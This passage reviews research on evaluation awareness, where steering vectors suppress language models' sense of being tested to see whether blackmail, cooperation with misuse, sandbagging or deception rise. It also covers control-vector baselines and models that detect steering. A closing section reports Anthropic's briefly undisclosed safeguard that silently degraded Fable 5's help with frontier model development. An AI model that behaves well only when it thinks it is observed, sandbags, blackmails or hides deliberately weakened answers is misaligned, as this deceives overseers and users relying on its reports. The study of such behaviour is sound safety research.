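Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5. Hua, the type-hint study's first author, noted that steering made this model mention tests less often but hardly changed its rate of misconduct. Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios that resembled the honeypots, and Hua suggested that the model's good behaviour may therefore have depended less on thinking it was being tested.

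Hua wanted Anthropic to steer more layers and bring verbalised awareness down to zero, which would give more confidence that unverbalised awareness was gone too. A commenter objected that steering might leave the awareness in place and only stop the model from talking about it, for instance by making the model less inclined to explain its reasons. Hua replied that the two kinds of awareness probably decrease together, especially when the vector comes from contrasting prompts instead of examples of a model mentioning a test.

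Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that steering nearly eliminated mentions of a test in a blackmail scenario. The researchers also looked for unverbalised awareness of the test, using an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. Steering reduced this awareness substantially, but the rate remained fairly high.

That rate may be an overestimate. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any token suggested that the model knew it was being tested. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 64% of responses from a model with no awareness.

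For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used four vectors from contrasting prompts. It replaced its earlier random-feature controls with vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station." In audits where another model invents scenarios and scores the responses, only the testing-versus-conversation vector clearly increased misconduct, while the other awareness vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Opus 4.6 steered with that vector scored worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

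The increase was mainly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model. Misconduct stayed near zero in separate tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Steering also did not improve the model's answers to biology questions, which it might have done if the model had been withholding correct answers because it recognised a test.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. One is that the model would also cooperate more in real use, so the ordinary tests make it look too safe. The other is that checking whether a situation is a test helps the model detect misuse, in real use as well as in tests. In that case, suppressing awareness removes a safeguard, and the steered results make the model look too dangerous.

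The results for Claude Mythos Preview were similar. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three vectors, which contrast prompts about noticing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing any of them moderately increased misconduct, again mainly cooperation with misuse, but the rate stayed below that of Opus 4.6 without steering. Deception scores rose slightly on average, but no response scored above 4 out of 10. The tests used an early version of the model.

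Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports significant awareness of being tested or graded, which the models did not always verbalise. Awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment. Suppressing it changed how Mythos 5 communicated in programming tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found much more verbalised awareness than in earlier models but only modest effects on behaviour.

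### Unrelated vectors with large effects

In 2026, a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) repeated Anthropic's experiment on GLM-5, a model whose weights anyone can download. They steered the model at every layer in a scenario where it can resort to blackmail. They also checked that it could still do mathematics and use software tools.

The team tried many unrelated control vectors, including one made from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the work, reports that this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector built to suppress awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many statements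 that the scenario was a test.

The effects did not always increase steadily with steering strength, so a result at one strength may not hold at another. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting a real effect of awareness, but wanted more evidence before relying on them.

Anthropic used the same kind of control for Opus 4.6, where the effects were small. The difference could come from the model, the scenario or the particular sentences. Like the bookshelf vector, the one vector that clearly increased Opus 4.6's misconduct came from a single pair of sentences. Another vector, averaged over many prompts about being tested, had a smaller effect. Averaging tends to cancel differences peculiar to one pair, so the vector with the strongest effect was also more likely to contain something unrelated to testing.

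Unrelated vectors are a useful baseline because they show how large an effect a vector can have without any relevant meaning. Smith suggests that laboratories should rely on them less because they are not neutral, but a control does not have to be neutral to be useful. The GLM-5 result is a reason to use many more unrelated vectors and to check whether the targeted vector has a larger effect than nearly all of them.

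Another experiment shows that even a random vector can have a large effect. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026) describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts that said either a script or a human would evaluate the answer. The researchers applied it to one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. A commenter then repeated some of the tests with a version of this vector and with a random vector of the same length. In the table, positive strengths of the grading vector steer the model towards evaluation by a script.

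| Test | Grading vector, −0.3 | Grading vector, +0.3 | Random vector, −0.3 | Random vector, +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct in a murder scenario | 14% | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Misconduct in a leaking scenario | 34% | 92% | 94% | 48% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 88.1% | 79.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% |

In the leaking scenario, reversing the random vector changed the rate by 46 percentage points, compared with 58 for the grading vector. The misconduct rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs for each, and a 46-point gap between two sets of 50 would very rarely occur by chance. In the murder scenario and on TruthfulQA, however, the grading vector had a much larger effect than the random one. A vector's advantage over a random control can therefore be large on one test and small on another.

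The commenter also found that the grading vector mixed two contrasts. The prompts differed both in who would evaluate the answer and in whether the evaluator would reward exact correctness or overall quality. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the first contrast and 0.76 with the second. The phrase "automated grading" therefore describes only part of what the vector changes.

### From a change in behaviour to its cause

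If steering makes a model mention tests less often and misbehave more often, its awareness of being tested may have been holding the misbehaviour back, but the vector could also have affected both separately. Or mentioning a test may itself prevent misconduct, in which case unverbalised awareness may matter very little. Anthropic raised this last possibility for Sonnet 4.5.

The bookshelf result also has two possible explanations. The vector may have changed blackmail directly, or it may have happened to change awareness, which then changed blackmail. Statements about a test increased when the team steered towards the top shelf, which fits the second explanation. If that is right, awareness does affect GLM-5's behaviour, but the meaning of the sentences used to build a vector is a poor predictor of what the vector does.

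Comparing responses that mention a test with those that do not can help show whether a steering vector changes behaviour only by changing awareness. Suppose a model mentions a test in 80% of runs and never blackmails in those, but blackmails in half of the others, so the overall blackmail rate is 10%. If steering reduces mentions to 20% of runs and changes nothing else, the overall rate should rise to 40%, which is half of the remaining 80%. If it rises to only 15%, the rate among runs without a mention must have fallen from 50% to about 19%. The vector would then have reduced awareness and also reduced blackmail by another route.

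The UK AISI team saw this pattern with GLM-5. One vector reduced mentions of a test, and it also reduced blackmail in the runs with no such mention. The comparison is not conclusive, because the runs in which steering removes the mention may differ from those that never had one, and awareness can remain even when it is not verbalised.

In June 2026, a researcher examined separately whether a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detects a test and whether it controls sandbagging, which means deliberately answering below one's ability. To find the direction, the researcher wrote four versions of each question, framed as either a test or real use and written in either a benchmark format or a natural one. This prevented the direction from merely detecting the format.

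The researcher scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction at layer 24 looked best at first, scoring about 0.99 on wording like that used to find it. It scored only 0.64 on new wording, no better than the controls, because it mostly reflected the particular phrases. The direction at layer 12 scored 0.90 on new wording.

Steering at layer 12 hardly affected sandbagging. Accuracy on 300 questions changed by 1.8 percentage points between the two extremes of steering strength, less than the 5-point minimum the researcher had set in advance. This change was not clearly different from the effects of 24 random directions. At layer 24, accuracy changed by 11.3 points, but this was the opposite of the expected effect, and random steering could produce a change as large. The steering direction also did not predict which questions the model would sandbag.

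These results show that a direction can detect a test without controlling how the model responds to it. They are weaker evidence that awareness has no effect on sandbagging. The steering was very gentle and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The prompt also told the model to sandbag, which gave it a reason to do so whether or not it recognised a test. In the type-hint study, by contrast, training had made the behaviour depend on recognising a test, and steering changed the behaviour.

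Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the test so that the model doesn't recognise it, instead of steering the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that told a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. UK AISI has built a more realistic test that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Four models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, performed close to chance when asked to tell its transcripts from real coding sessions.

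### Range and reliability

Steering works only within a limited range of strengths. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) varied 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet by factors from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. Unexpectedly, all 29 features had the same usable range.

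That range applies only to the model and units in that study. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose a strength of 0.1 because it was roughly the highest that rarely produced garbled or otherwise unusual output. Qwen3.6-27B stayed coherent under moderate steering towards either kind of grader, but its accuracy on competition mathematics fell slightly.

Features also had effects unrelated to their labels, even within the usable range. When researchers increased a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed them by 3.9%. Anthropic noted that it had labelled features by the texts that activate them, which may not match the behaviour the features produce. This limitation also applies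 to the labels on Sonnet 4.5's awareness features.

Other researchers found in 2024 that some steering vectors push many inputs the wrong way, even when the average effect is as intended. For example, a vector might raise the chance of an honest answer by 20 percentage points on 60 questions and lower it by 10 points on 40 others. The average would rise by 8 points, even though the model became less honest on 40% of the questions. Later work found that steering is more reliable when the differences between the two texts in each pair point in similar directions across pairs. Steer2Edit's vectors, which average over many responses, should therefore be more reliable than a vector from a single pair of sentences.

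Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in the honeypots before steering, so steering could only raise its rate of misaligned actions or leave it unchanged. A vector that made some responses safer and others more harmful would therefore appear only to increase harm. Tests on scenarios where the unsteered model sometimes misbehaves would show changes in both directions.

The steering itself might also reveal that a test is under way. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a steering vector and what concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors, including ones for concepts it had not seen in training. Because these models were trained for the task, the result does not show that ordinary models detect steering, but an auditor cannot assume that steering is always undetectable.

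### Undisclosed steering in Fable 5

Developers can also steer a model while customers are using it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the system card described a safeguard against requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the original wording, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which includes LoRA adapters. Users would not see that the safeguard was active.

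Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its reason for the safeguard was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers' work on powerful systems that pose similar risks but lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that a technical barrier would also stop those most willing to break them.

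Willison objected to a model silently giving worse answers to slow research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals, and thought the justification sounded like science fiction. Many researchers also criticised the policy. When a safeguard is hidden, a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is incapable or restricted. Tests of the model's abilities in these areas could also give misleadingly low results.

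On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the description with one of a different safeguard. Requests that trigger it in the company's apps now go to a less capable Claude Opus model, and the app tells the user which model answered. Anthropic still aimed to limit help with frontier model development but stopped hiding the restriction.
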